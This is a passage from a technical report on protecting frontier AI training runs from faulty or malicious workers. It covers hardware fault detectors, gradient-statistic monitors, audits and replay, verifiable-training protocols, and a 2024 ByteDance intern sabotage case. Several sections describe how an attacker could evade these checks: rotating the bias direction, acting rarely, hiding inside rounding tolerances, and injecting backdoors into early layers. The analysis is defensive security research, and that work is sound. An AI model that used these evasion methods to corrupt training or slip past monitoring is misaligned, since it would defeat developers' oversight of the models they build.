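so the column sums of dV and dO must agree. This one comparison can also reveal errors in earlier calculations that would stop the rows of P from adding up to 1.

The second kind of check compares results that the run already computes twice. To save memory, training systems discard many activations after the forward pass and recompute them in the backward pass. If the software is deterministic, the two results must match bit for bit. AEGIS reduces each result to a short fingerprint and compares the fingerprints. In a chain of recomputed operations, it fingerprints only the last result, because an earlier error normally changes that result too.

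A fingerprint mismatch confirms an error by itself, but a checksum mismatch could still be due to rounding. AEGIS therefore saves the rows and columns involved and repeats that part of the multiplication later, while the GPU is waiting for other pipeline stages. If any of these calculations remain at the end of a step, AEGIS works on them for a short fixed period. It reports a checksum mismatch as an error only if the repeated result differs from the original. Engineers can then remove the GPU and restart from a checkpoint.

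ByteDance used AEGIS for 35 million GPU-hours, on jobs with around 10,000 GPUs. It found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three caused a visible failure, such as an undefined loss, and the training software's alarms did not detect the other 15. The rate was about one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, compared with one per 3.5 million for the interruptions that Meta reported. If Llama 3's run had the same ratio of silent to visible incidents, it would have had about 30 silent incidents in addition to Meta's six reported interruptions. This estimate is very rough because it rests on only three visible incidents and on different hardware.

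AEGIS slowed training by 0.86%. ByteDance kept the slowdown this small by running checksums on only a sample of the matrix multiplications. Checking every multiplication slowed training by an average of 2.35% in tests with up to 1,024 GPUs. Comparing repeated computations detected 12 of the 18 incidents, partly because it covers more kinds of operation and partly because the checksums ran so rarely.

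Lei and colleagues also tested eight machines with known faults, training on each ten times. AEGIS found all eight, while the manufacturer's diagnostic tests found two. But all eight had already shown silent corruption, so this test provides little evidence about the faults that AEGIS misses. Other checks, including repeated runs of whole training jobs, found one more faulty GPU, whose error had occurred in a part of the model that AEGIS did not cover.

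One of the eight machines had a fault in its high-bandwidth memory that changed a single bit of a stored number between the forward and backward passes. ECC should have corrected the error but did not react. No published Rowhammer attack has yet flipped a bit in this type of memory.

### From faults to sabotage

The pretraining results of Ma and colleagues suggest that a large run may tolerate false gradients from faulty servers, but not necessarily those chosen by an attacker. In a model with 8 billion parameters, a random error has only about 1/90,000 of its length in any one direction chosen in advance, while an attacker can put the whole length in that direction at every step. Real faults are not perfectly random, so this figure only illustrates the difference. An error of a few percent that is harmless when it comes from a broken chip could be dangerous when an attacker chooses it.

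The same applies to rare errors. In the tests by Altenbernd and colleagues, errors in one step out of 1,000 had no measurable effect. But if a replica used poisoned text in one step out of 1,000 over Llama 3's planned run, it would still process hundreds of times the amount that was enough to plant a simple backdoor in smaller models.

A faulty GPU also does not adapt to avoid detection. Every fault that AEGIS confirmed was reproducible on the same GPU, though the time between errors ranged from seconds to days. ByteDance recorded 13 incidents in the first half of the deployment and five in the second, as engineers removed the bad GPUs. An attacker could behave correctly during diagnostic tests and pause the attack for weeks after an alarm. Replacing the whole server would still end the attack, but replacing one GPU and keeping the same software might not.

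Ordinary faults make an attack somewhat harder to recognize, because if silent corruption occurs every week or two, engineers who find a false result have good reason to blame the chip. An error that never recurs might make them suspicious, but real hardware faults can also fail to recur. In addition to its confirmed reports, AEGIS issues a warning when one replica's checksum error is far larger than most of the others'. Six of its 21 warnings came from a single GPU over one month. Standard diagnostic tools could not reproduce the problem, but Lei and colleagues still considered the GPU highly suspicious.

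AEGIS has a more basic limitation as a defence against sabotage, because it runs on the machine it checks. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) notes that any checksum method is vulnerable even to an accidental fault in the checker itself. An attacker who controls the server can switch AEGIS off and report that nothing is wrong.

The attacker could leave AEGIS running. The checksum verifies that C is the product of A and B, but not that A and B are the right matrices. AEGIS would therefore miss swapped training text, as well as a gradient that the attacker changes after the last check. AEGIS catches broken chips with 0.86% overhead, but catching a malicious server would require more overhead.

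Ma and colleagues always compared results on the healthy server, in case the faulty one also made mistakes in the comparison. A developer worried about sabotage likewise needs a different machine to do the checking, and that machine needs to get the training text and weights from a source the suspect server cannot alter.

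## Monitoring: finding a corrupting worker from training statistics

Repeating a server's calculations on another machine takes a lot of compute, so a developer needs some idea of which server to check. Engineers already use statistics from training runs to catch faults and unstable training, and some of these statistics could also expose a worker that sends false gradients.

### What operators record

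| Statistic | Identifies the worker? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | No | One of 128 replicas supplies under 1% of it |
| Norm of the averaged gradient | No | Combines all replicas |
| Each replica's loss | Yes | The replica reports it itself |
| Each replica's gradient norm | Yes | Someone has to measure it before the all-reduce |
| Step time, power, temperature | Yes | Hardly depend on which numbers a machine sends |
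| Memory-error counters | Yes | Count hardware faults only |

Anyone who has the averaged gradient can calculate its norm, but not the norms of the 128 separate gradients. A single replica also has little effect on the combined figures. If one of the 128 replicas reports a loss of 2.2 instead of 2.0, the average loss rises by less than 0.002.

A subverted replica can report a normal loss and gradient norm. The GPUs that receive pieces of its gradient could calculate the norm themselves, but only if the pieces arrive before they are summed with those from other replicas. Power readings from outside the machine are harder to fake, but computing a gradient from poisoned text takes about as much power and time as computing one from clean text.

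Nvidia's *Megatron-LM to Megatron Bridge Guide* also lists an option to compare hashes of the replicas' weights at set intervals, but the comparison can't detect a false gradient that is already in the shared average.

### How engineers handle loss spikes

Most automatic alarms check for undefined values and sudden jumps. OLMo-core, an open training library, keeps histories of the loss and gradient norm and counts the spikes (*Source code for olmo_core.train.callbacks.stability_monitor*). AMD's *Fault tolerance and elastic training* advises users to keep checks for undefined values switched on. MindSpore, Huawei's training framework, can repeat a step after an abnormal loss or gradient norm.

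When a training step produces a suspicious value, the Nvidia software described in *core.rerun_state_machine* tries to find out whether hardware caused it. The software first repeats the step on the same GPU. A different result points to a passing hardware error. If the result is the same, the software repeats the step on another GPU, where a different result points to a lasting fault in the first GPU. If the results still agree, the software treats the value as correct for that input. It can repeat only the current step, so it would not detect that false gradients in earlier steps had caused a spike.

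The feature is off by default. When engineers turn it on, Nvidia's default settings check for undefined losses but not for spikes. The optional spike check triggers only when the loss is more than ten times the largest value observed. If that value was 2, the loss would have to exceed 20. Even a model guessing at random among Llama 3's 128,000 tokens would not trigger the check, because its loss would be only about 11.8.

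Engineers often respond to a spike by skipping the batch or adjusting the training settings, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*. This makes sense if the text or the settings caused the spike, but it would leave a bad worker in the run. In one experiment at Amazon, a faulty server produced undefined values while training a large model. Skipping the affected steps did not help, and training diverged after 1,500 steps.

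A global alarm doesn't show which worker to remove. According to the ByteDance paper, one corrupted gradient affects the update on every worker, which hides its source. In one case, engineers needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the faulty GPUs. They also had to consider other causes. Infrastructure caused three of the four incidents with undefined values in ByteDance's large jobs over one month, and the users' own code caused the other.

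### Limits on individual gradient values

A developer could also limit the damage without finding the worker. One enormous value can dominate the average even after ordinary clipping, so researchers at Amazon used 12 servers with known silent data corruption to test limits on each value separately.

One method used a fixed limit. The other compared each gradient value g with V, the optimizer's running average of its square. If g²/V exceeded a threshold θ, the software reduced g's magnitude to √(θV) and kept its sign.

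With a high learning rate and no such limits, training diverged on one server. Five servers ended with a loss more than 0.5% higher than a healthy server's. The strictest fixed limit reduced this number to zero but raised the healthy server's loss from 2.613 to 2.671. With either of two looser fixed limits, training still diverged on one server.

The limits based on V did better. With θ = 100, no server diverged and only one was clearly worse, while the healthy server's loss rose to 2.629. But neither kind of limit prevented the undefined values in the larger model.

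A threshold of 100 still allows a value ten times its usual size. These limits can therefore reduce the effects of a broken chip, but an attacker who makes small, steady changes would never reach them.

### Alarms that compare steps or workers

Altenbernd and colleagues look for sudden changes in the size of the optimizer's updates. Let R be the typical update size in the group of parameters that is changing most. Their alarm goes off when

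|R_t − R_(t−1)| > μ / (α√ΔG),

where μ is the average change during warm-up, ΔG is the rise in the gradient norm since the previous step and α sets the sensitivity. They chose α = 0.05, which gave no false alarms in runs without faults. If the norm rises by 1, the change in R has to be 20 times the usual one, but if it rises by 100, twice the usual change is enough.

In tests, repeating the flagged steps brought the final loss back to normal, and the detector slowed training by about 1%. However, if the gradient norm does not rise, the threshold is infinite, so an attacker who keeps the norm steady would not trigger the detector.

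Each worker can run this check on its own gradient before the all-reduce, which identifies the faulty device. If the workers run it afterwards, they all get the same answer and avoid separate false alarms on thousands of devices, but they can't tell which device is at fault.

Xia and colleagues measure how much a block changes the size of the activations at several layers, then compare each GPU's figure with the median of the others. They tested this on six GPUs by corrupting either 10 or 100,000 values at a time. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the check caught every fault when the threshold was sensitive, but it raised false alarms in 33 of 200 normal steps. A threshold 2.5 times as high removed the false alarms, but the check then caught only 35% of the 10-value faults and 85% of the 100,000-value faults.

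The comparison also misses most faults in the queries and keys, so the team calculates those twice. Watching the loss is even less effective. In a test with small faults, the final loss with a loss-spike alarm was 0.017 above normal, the same as with no protection. The method from Altenbernd and colleagues reduced the difference only to 0.011 and slowed this model's training by 12%.

### Scoring contributors in open runs

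Training runs that accept anonymous participants over the internet have to judge each contribution. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Templar project trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model this way. Participants, called peers, earned cryptocurrency for useful work.

A computer called a validator tests a peer's proposed change Δ on a random sample of text D:

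score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D).

Here L is the loss, θ the current weights and β a small step size. A positive score means the change improved the model. A peer's score could vary widely between rounds, so the validator ranked peers against each other and kept a chess-style rating for them. It tested five peers per round and averaged the changes from the 15 with the highest overall scores.

Each peer also had its own assigned text. The validator checked whether the peer's change helped more on that text than on other text, as it should if the peer had trained on it. This made it harder to earn money by copying another peer's work. The system also scaled all contributions to the same length before averaging them.

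*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's later training of a model with 72 billion parameters. On average, 24.4 peers were active at each step and 16.9 contributed to the update. The system accepted at most 20 contributors and kept spare peers ready, so the difference does not show how many peers cheated. Neither paper reports how many peers the project rejected for cheating. The simulations in the first paper included a peer with extra data and one that had fallen behind, but no malicious peer.

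Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the system could miss some malicious behaviour, and that a bad contribution could get through before the peer's score falls. A peer could also combine a useful change with one that helps train a backdoor and still get a good score, unless the random text happened to contain the trigger.

Scoring all 128 Llama 3 replicas on one sequence each would add only about 2% to the arithmetic in a training step. But the scorer would need each replica's complete gradient, which an all-reduce does not provide.

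### How long a steady bias can stay hidden

A test that averages over many steps, as worker momentum does, can reveal a bias too small to notice in one step. Suppose the receivers take a replica's gradient, subtract the average of the other replicas' gradients, and average this difference over T steps to get D. The subtraction removes the true gradient, which all replicas share.

1. If the noise in one gradient has typical length σ, an honest replica's ‖D‖² is about σ²/T.
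2. By chance, ‖D‖² varies around this value with a standard deviation of (σ²/T)·√(2/k). Here k is the effective dimension, roughly the number of independent directions over which the noise is spread. If the variances in those directions are λ₁, λ₂, …, then k = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ².
3. A constant bias of length rσ adds r²σ² to ‖D‖² on average, however long the test lasts.
4. The bias stands out by c standard deviations once r²σ² is larger than c·(σ²/T)·√(2/k), which means

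T > c·√(2/k) / r².

For a bias of 1% of the noise (r = 0.01), with k = 1,000 and c = 3, T is about 1,300 steps, or a little over two hours at six seconds per step. By then, the attacked replica has about a 50% chance of exceeding the threshold. To stand out in a single step, the bias would have to be about 37% of the noise.

The number of steps the test takes depends on k, whose value is an assumption. The test takes about 4,200 steps with k = 100 and about 42 with k = 1,000,000, because the length of the noise varies less when the noise is spread over more directions.

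### How an attacker could weaken the test

The formula assumes independent Gaussian noise, the same data distribution for every replica and a bias that never changes. An attacker can break the last assumption by changing the direction of the bias. With the numbers above, a replica that switched to an unrelated direction every 1,000 steps would not be expected to reach the threshold. Pushing in a new random direction at every step would be even harder to detect, but the pushes would mostly cancel out and do little to plant a backdoor.

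An attacker can also avoid detection by acting rarely. If the attacker adds the bias in only one step out of 100, the average bias is 100 times smaller and detection takes 10,000 times as long. That is 13 million steps, while Meta planned only 1.2 million for Llama 3. Acting in one step out of 4,800 would be enough to spread 250 poisoned documents over the run. If each malicious gradient then had a bias of a third of the noise, detecting it from the average would take more than 25 million steps. It is unclear whether the bias from a batch of poisoned text would stay below a third of the noise.

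Uneven data can make honest replicas look suspicious. If one replica always receives more computer code than the others, its gradients have a real and constant bias, which stands out more in a longer test. Noisier gradients can also make a replica stand out, but this effect doesn't depend on the length of the test. With k = 1,000, a replica whose noise has 14% more variance than the others' will average about three standard deviations above normal. Shuffling the text thoroughly reduces both problems.

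### Storing the averages

Storing a full average gradient for each of 128 replicas of a 405-billion-parameter model would take 207 TB in 32-bit numbers. Random projection makes this much smaller. One method that needs little compute assigns each parameter a random sign and one of 10,000 buckets, then adds the signed gradient values in each bucket. The resulting 10,000 numbers roughly preserve the gradient's length, and averaging them over time gives the same result as projecting the average gradient.

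These numbers take up about 5 MB for all 128 replicas. The projection adds random error, which lowers the effective dimension from 1,000 to about 910 and makes the test about 5% slower. With only 1,000 buckets, the test would be about 40% slower.

The receivers have to calculate the projection themselves and keep the signs and buckets secret, or an attacker could choose a bias that the projection hides. To do this they need each replica's separate gradient, so the test requires most of the communication that robust aggregation does, but far less storage.

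### False alarms

A threshold of three standard deviations is too low for a long run. With k = 1,000, an honest replica exceeds it about 0.2% of the time. The table shows what happens if the system checks every replica at each of 1.2 million steps.

| | 128 replicas | 4,096 replicas |
|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 154 million | 4.9 billion |
| Expected false alarms at c = 3 | 300,000 | 9.5 million |
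| c needed for about one false alarm | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Steps to detect a 1% bias at that c | 2,800 | 3,000 |

Consecutive averages overlap, so these alarms would come in clusters, and there would be fewer separate incidents than alarms. In theory, avoiding nearly all of these alarms only doubles the detection time.

Extreme values are more common in gradients than the Gaussian assumption implies, so the real thresholds would have to be higher. Engineers can't learn how much higher from a short test, because an event that should happen once in 154 million checks will probably not appear in a few thousand steps. The final threshold that Xia and colleagues chose gave no false alarms in 200 normal steps, but that result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 1.5% per step, or as many as 18,000 false alarms over 1.2 million steps. Removing a server after each alarm would be impractical,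 but repeating the step would add only about 1.5% to the computation.

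## Recomputation and replay: checking a worker's results directly

Statistical tests can only flag a worker as suspicious. Confirming that a gradient is wrong requires repeating the calculation on another machine and comparing the results. A developer can repeat every calculation, a random sample, or only those flagged as suspicious.

### Repeating everything

Suppose three replicas process the same text with the same weights. If one of them is malicious, the other two still agree, and a majority vote gives the correct gradient. Two replicas aren't enough, because a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. More generally, *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proves that a system has to compute each gradient at least 2s + 1 times to recover the exact sum of the gradients when s workers are malicious.

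DRACO achieves this minimum with either of two codes. The repetition code divides workers into groups of 2s + 1. Within each group, every worker computes the same gradients, and the server takes a majority vote. The cyclic code arranges the gradients in a circle, and each worker sends a weighted combination of 2s + 1 neighbouring gradients that it has computed. The server uses the overlaps to identify which workers sent false combinations, then recovers the sum from the others. With either code, training produces exactly the model it would have produced without an attack, which no robust aggregation rule can guarantee.

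In one test, 45 workers, five of them malicious, trained the image classifier ResNet-152. An average step took 68 seconds with the repetition code and 30 seconds with plain averaging. The code raised the time spent computing gradients from 1.6 seconds to about 21, but sending them took even longer, so the whole step took only about 2.3 times as long. In a frontier run, computation takes up most of a step, so tolerating one bad replica would roughly triple the cost. Llama 3 would have needed about 49,000 GPUs instead of 16,384 to finish in the same time.

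*DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) reduces the number of copies by allowing a few bad results through. Workers form random groups of r and vote within each group. The system then averages the winning gradients in larger batches and applies a robust rule, such as the median, to those averages. A false gradient can win the vote only if bad workers outnumber honest ones in a group. If the q bad workers are a small enough share of the total, groups of r = 3 + 2 log₂ q are large enough to leave at most about ten false gradients, with 99% probability.

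With 100 bad workers, DETOX needs 17 copies of each gradient, while DRACO needs 201. With a single bad worker, both need three.

### Spot checks

Checking a random sample of steps takes much less computation, but the worker must not be able to change its reported results once it knows which steps the developer will check. It must therefore first publish a commitment, a hash that fixes a piece of data without revealing it.

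1. At each step, the worker commits to its starting weights, its training text and its gradient.
2. The machines that receive the gradient check it against the hash, so the worker can't commit to one gradient and send another.
3. The developer then picks steps at random.
4. A trusted machine repeats those steps and compares the results with the commitments.

Suppose the developer checks each step with probability q, and the worker has corrupted k steps. One corrupted step escapes with probability 1 − q. The choices are independent, so all k escape with probability (1 − q)ᵏ, and the developer catches at least one with probability

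1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

The pipeline backdoor by Ersoy and colleagues took ten injections in a run of 750 steps. Checking 1% of steps would catch it about 10% of the time, because 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096. Checking 10% would catch it about 65% of the time. To catch it 95% of the time, the developer would have to check about 26% of steps, because 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.259.

The table compares this with the data-poisoning attacks estimated earlier for one of 128 Llama 3 replicas.

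| Attack | Corrupted steps | Caught at 1% | Caught at 10% | Rate for 95% certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 poisoned documents, packed together | 3 | 3% | 27% | 63% |
| Pipeline backdoor | 10 | 10% | 65% | 26% |
| 2,000 poisoned documents, packed together | 26 | 23% | 94% | 11% |
| 250 poisoned documents, one per step | 250 | 92% | Over 99.9% | 1.2% |

Audits work well alongside statistical checks on a worker's gradients. Spreading an attack over many steps makes it harder to detect from averages of those gradients, but gives an auditor more chances to catch it. An attacker who concentrates the poisoned text in three steps will probably escape a 1% audit, but the gradients from those steps are more likely to look unusual because they come entirely from poisoned text.

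### What a spot check costs

An auditor can't repeat a step without the weights from its start. Saving 810 GB of weights for each of Llama 3's 1.2 million planned steps would take nearly an exabyte of storage, so it makes more sense to audit during the run. A spare replica could receive new weights along with the others and work one step behind them, repeating the step of one replica chosen at random. The added computation and the audit rate would both be 1/128, or 0.8%.

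At this rate, a replica that cheated at every step would go undetected for 128 steps on average, or about 13 minutes. By then it could have processed 40 times as much text as the 250 poisoned documents contain. Engineers would have to go back to a checkpoint from before the attack, and they might not know when it began. They could repeat the replica's first step after each saved checkpoint, but an attacker who cheated only occasionally might have been honest in all of those steps.

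Repeating a whole replica's work also doesn't show which of its sixteen servers cheated. If the servers commit to the activations and gradients they exchange, a single spare server can repeat one pipeline stage. A given audit rate takes the same amount of compute, but a mismatch then identifies the server responsible.

### Comparing successive states

Random checks are a poor way to catch the pipeline backdoor because the attacker added changes directly to the weights, outside the normal update rule. A developer could detect those changes without repeating any forward or backward pass.

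Each step should start with the weights that the previous step ended with. If the worker commits to a hash of each, any change between steps makes the two hashes differ. The attacker could avoid this by including the change in the weights it reports at the end of a step. But those weights should also match what the optimizer computes from the old weights, its running averages and the gradient. This calculation takes only a few operations per weight, so another machine could repeat it at every step, which would catch all ten injections.

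The attacker would then have to disguise the change as a gradient, and AdamW limits how far one gradient can move a weight. Ersoy and colleagues trained their backdoor for 500 steps, with the same peak learning rate as the real run, so each of the ten injections could move a weight as far as 50 ordinary steps could. Pushing the whole change through the optimizer might take up to 500 corrupted steps, and a 1% audit would catch that more than 99% of the time. If the attacker managed it in 100 steps, the audit would catch it 63% of the time.

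### Why honest reruns differ

All these checks rely on two honest machines getting the same result. Honest machines often get different results because computers round after every addition, so the order of additions matters. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

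A matrix multiplication consists of many long sums, which a GPU splits among its cores. GPUs with different numbers of cores split them differently. The software can also choose among several kernels, or GPU programs, for the same operation, and these may add the numbers in different orders. Delays in reading memory can also change the order.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU. They used the same software version and random seed and turned on deterministic settings, but the weights still diverged between GPU types. Repeated runs on the same type of GPU gave identical weights.

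This helps a developer whose data centre has only one type of GPU. In tests by Ma and colleagues, a compiler that fixed the order of operations made all the healthy servers produce identical results. AEGIS, ByteDance's fault detector, also relies on deterministic calculations, and Lei and colleagues ran it on jobs with around 10,000 GPUs. Fixing the order can still slow the calculations, because the software can't always use the fastest kernel or add up partial results as they arrive.

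Exact agreement between different types of GPU takes more computing time. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes RepOps, a library that performs additions in the same order on any hardware. It slows large matrix multiplications by less than 30%. With RepOps, both training and ordinary use of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took about 60% longer on an A100 GPU.

### What a tolerance lets through

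An auditor could instead accept any gradient that is close enough to its own. The tolerance has to be at least as large as the rounding differences between honest machines. But those differences are spread across all the parameters, while an attacker can put the whole permitted error into one direction.

Even auditing every step does not make up for a loose tolerance. Suppose the auditor tolerates an error of 0.1% of the gradient's length. An attacker could then add a thousandth of a poisoned gradient at every step and pass every audit. If these small changes simply added up, 3,000 steps, or about five hours of training, would have the same effect as three fully poisoned steps, the number needed to process 250 documents. This estimate is crude because the weights change and the model partly forgets.

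A bit-for-bit comparison allows no tolerance in which a worker could hide small changes. If the developer can't reproduce results exactly, the auditor should at least average the differences between each worker's results and the recomputed ones over many steps to look for a steady bias.

### Replay after an alarm

ByteDance uses replay to find faulty machines in production. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* describes its system, ByteRobust, and the training jobs it works on, including one that trained a model of more than 200 billion parameters on 9,600 GPUs. When standard tests, a restart and a return to older code don't fix a problem, ByteRobust reruns the job on small groups of machines, with fewer layers and replicas.

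ByteRobust does this twice, with different groups. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered from 0 to 23, and number 13 is faulty. ByteRobust first puts consecutive machines in groups of four, and the fault appears in the group of 12, 13, 14 and 15. It then groups the machines by the remainder when their number is divided by six, and the fault appears in the group of 1, 7, 13 and 19. Only machine 13 is in both groups. Two rounds are enough even with 1,200 machines, if only one is faulty.

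Across 19 jobs with at least 9,600 GPUs each, only 1.23% of failures needed this dual-phase replay. The replay works only if the fault appears again in both rounds, and even a broken chip may not repeat its fault. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on a GPU with a known fault, and the loss diverged in only one run.

A malicious server could behave correctly during ByteRobust's replay, which tests the machine's current behavior. An audit with commitments instead checks the machine's earlier work, using different hardware. ByteRobust's replay also starts only after an alarm, and a quiet backdoor might never trigger one.

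### Proof-of-learning and its weaknesses

Researchers have also designed protocols that let a customer check the work of an outside company it pays to train a model. The customer distrusts the whole company rather than one machine, but the same methods could check a replica.

Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021. The trainer saves copies of the weights during the run and keeps a record of the data. A verifier then reruns selected stretches of training between saved copies and accepts the run if the resulting weights are close enough to the trainer's. According to Arun and colleagues, the verifier selects the stretches where the weights changed most, since honest training usually changes them only a little at a time.

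Both choices help an attacker. Srivastava and colleagues cite three studies showing that a dishonest trainer can fool the protocol, partly by exploiting the allowance for rounding errors. An attacker who makes small changes also has a good chance of avoiding the stretches that the verifier checks. For this reason, Seddik and colleagues, who later developed their own method, consider proof-of-learning ineffective against backdoors. They add that a later variant by Choi and colleagues, which checks whether the model has briefly memorised the data it was supposedly just trained on, does not detect backdoors either.

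### Exact reruns on different GPUs

Srivastava and colleagues remove the tolerance. In their method, optimistic verifiable training, the customer accepts the model unless an auditor challenges it. If one does, the auditor retrains the model and compares hashes of the weights.

To get exact agreement on different GPUs, the trainer and the auditor both calculate with more precision than the model needs and round after each layer. This removes most differences, but not those near a rounding boundary. If one GPU gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, they round to 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and the auditor copies those choices.

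Both sides store their hashes in a Merkle tree, where each hash covers the two below it and the top hash covers the entire run. If the top hashes differ, the two sides compare hashes down the tree until they find the first step where they disagree. For 1.2 million steps, this takes about 21 comparisons.

The method detects any change to the recorded weights if at least one auditor is honest. A dishonest trainer could still falsify the rounding log, but Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer could not plant a chosen backdoor this way, because auditors needed only 20 to 25 logged choices per step. They leave distributed training to future work.

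The size of the log is a bigger obstacle for a frontier model. The log took about 20 MB for a single step of GPT-2 with 512 tokens. At the width, depth and batch size of Llama 3, it would take on the order of 100 TB per step. An auditor with the same type of GPU could avoid this storage problem by fixing the order of operations.

### Two workers and a small referee

Verde settles disputes between two workers that run the same training program. It needs a trusted referee, but the referee can be much too small to train the model.

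1. Both workers send hashes of their weights and optimizer state at a few points in the run. The referee finds the first point where they differ.
2. The workers repeat the stretch just before that point and send hashes at shorter intervals, until they have narrowed the dispute down to one training step.
3. They send hashes of the input and output of every operation in that step, such as each matrix multiplication.
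4. The referee finds the first operation where the inputs match but the outputs don't, and repeats only that one.

This gives the correct result if either worker is honest. Verde needs only two copies, rather than DRACO's three, because its referee does a small piece of the calculation itself, whereas DRACO's server only combines what it receives. With 20 hashes per round, each worker repeats less than 6% of its training to settle a dispute.

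Most of the extra compute goes to the second copy. If both workers also use RepOps, with its 60% slowdown, training takes about 3.2 times as much compute as ordinary training. A developer could reduce this by duplicating only a random sample of steps and using the referee when the results differ.

Hashing is fast enough for some of a worker's data but not for all of it. On an Apple M3 chip, Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to hash the weights and optimizer state of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, or roughly 6 GB per second. At that speed, a Llama 3 server could hash its 2.4 GB of master weights and running averages in less than half a second. But its 32-bit gradients fill about 101 GB and would take 16 seconds to hash, much longer than a training step. Committing to every gradient would require faster hashing, perhaps on the GPUs.

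### Repeating only the last layers

*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes an audit called Proof-of-Training-Steps that takes less compute. The auditor starts with the same weights as the trainer and runs the declared text through the whole model, but calculates new weights only for the last layer or last few layers. The auditor then measures how far these weights are from the trainer's. Most of the saving comes from stopping the backward pass early.

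In fine-tuning tests, the trainer secretly replaced part of a batch with text containing a backdoor trigger. For most of the models, checking only the last layer revealed the attack when 10% of the batch was poisoned. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, that check required 50% of the batch to be poisoned, though checking a few more layers improved detection. One poisoned sequence among a Llama 3 replica's 16 would be about 6%, which is below the lowest share tested.

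The tolerance causes these limits. Any change in the text normally changes the last layer's gradient, so a bit-for-bit comparison could detect much smaller amounts of poison.

The auditor also never recalculates the early layers, and it starts the next step from whatever weights the trainer reports. Even with exact comparison, a trainer could therefore add a backdoor directly to an early layer and pass every check. Ersoy and colleagues did almost exactly this when they altered the second of four pipeline stages.

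| Method | Largest language model tested | Cost | Main weakness against one malicious machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteRobust replay | More than 200 billion parameters | Training stops; incidents with undefined losses took 71 minutes on average to resolve, by any method | The machine can behave during replay |
| Proof-of-learning | GPT-2, 117 million, in a later comparison | 2.78 GB for each saved copy, plus the reruns | Small changes can pass |
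| Optimistic verifiable training | GPT-2, 117 million | Trainer takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times | Repeats the entire run |
| Verde | Llama, 1 billion | At least two full copies, each about 60% slower with RepOps | Needs an honest copy of each calculation |
| Proof-of-Training-Steps | Qwen, 1.5 billion | As little as a third of a training step for each step checked | Ignores early layers |

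### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof of training would need neither the second copy nor the trusted auditor. The worker would attach a short proof to its result, and anyone could check the proof quickly without repeating the calculation. A worker that had not followed the program would have practically no chance of producing a valid proof, whatever hardware it used.

The problem is that creating the proof takes far more computation than running the program itself, at least 10,000 times as much by Arun and colleagues' February 2025 estimate. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step of an image classifier with about 10 million parameters, on a batch of 16 images. Their own method took 6 seconds for the same task.

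At 10,000 times the computation of training, proving one six-second step of Llama 3 would occupy the whole cluster for almost 17 hours, and proving the planned run would take more than 2,000 years. Even if proof systems have become 100 times faster since early 2025, a complete proof in 2026 would still take 100 times as much computation as the training. Proving a random 1% of steps would then double the total computation, while repeating the same steps on a spare replica would add 1%. Proofs are therefore more promising for small, valuable calculations than for a frontier run.

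### Correct calculations on the wrong text

Repeating a calculation shows only that the output follows from the input. If a replica has swapped its training text and the auditor gets the text from that replica, the rerun produces exactly the same gradient and the replica passes. A cryptographic proof covering only the arithmetic would also be valid.

The developer has to commit to the data before the run, for example with the signed manifest described earlier, because a worker making its own commitment could commit to the poisoned text. The auditor also has to take the text from trusted storage. The manifest has to fix the order of the documents, because otherwise the worker could choose the approved documents that best served its purpose.

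Repeating a middle stage of a pipeline shows that it handled its incoming activations correctly, but not that those activations came from the right text. So the committed hash of each stage's input must also match the committed hash of the previous stage's output, all the way back to the manifest. An auditor who repeats the last stage must also take the correct next tokens from trusted storage.

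## Threat assessments: how much priority gradient integrity deserves

The best-documented sabotage of AI training so far took place at ByteDance in 2024. It involved an intern who already had a login, and it did not require the mathematics of Byzantine attacks.

### The ByteDance case

ByteDance dismissed the intern in August 2024 but did not comment publicly until October, when rumours were spreading online. In a statement that Futurism quotes in English, the company confirmed that he had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project. It added that the interference had not affected its commercial projects or its large models.

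Yicai Global's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* describes a rumour that the intern had inserted broken code because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources, causing losses of tens of millions of dollars. The headline of Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (2024) put the damage at $10 million. ByteDance called the reports of millions in losses and more than 8,000 affected GPUs "seriously exaggerated", according to NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore*.

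In November 2024, news broke that ByteDance was suing the intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), plus 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology (Wang and Jin, *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*). A court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the larger claim and the demand for an apology. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧*, 2026).

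Tian admits that he interfered, but he and his former colleagues disagree about how much. He said on a podcast that he had intervened manually about five times over roughly ten days, using a program written by GPT to stop or freeze another intern's jobs. According to 凤凰网's *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇获近3000万美元融资，创办世界模型公司叫板李飞飞* (2026), he told Bloomberg that he had wanted to free computing power for other researchers, and called his interference a vigilante act.

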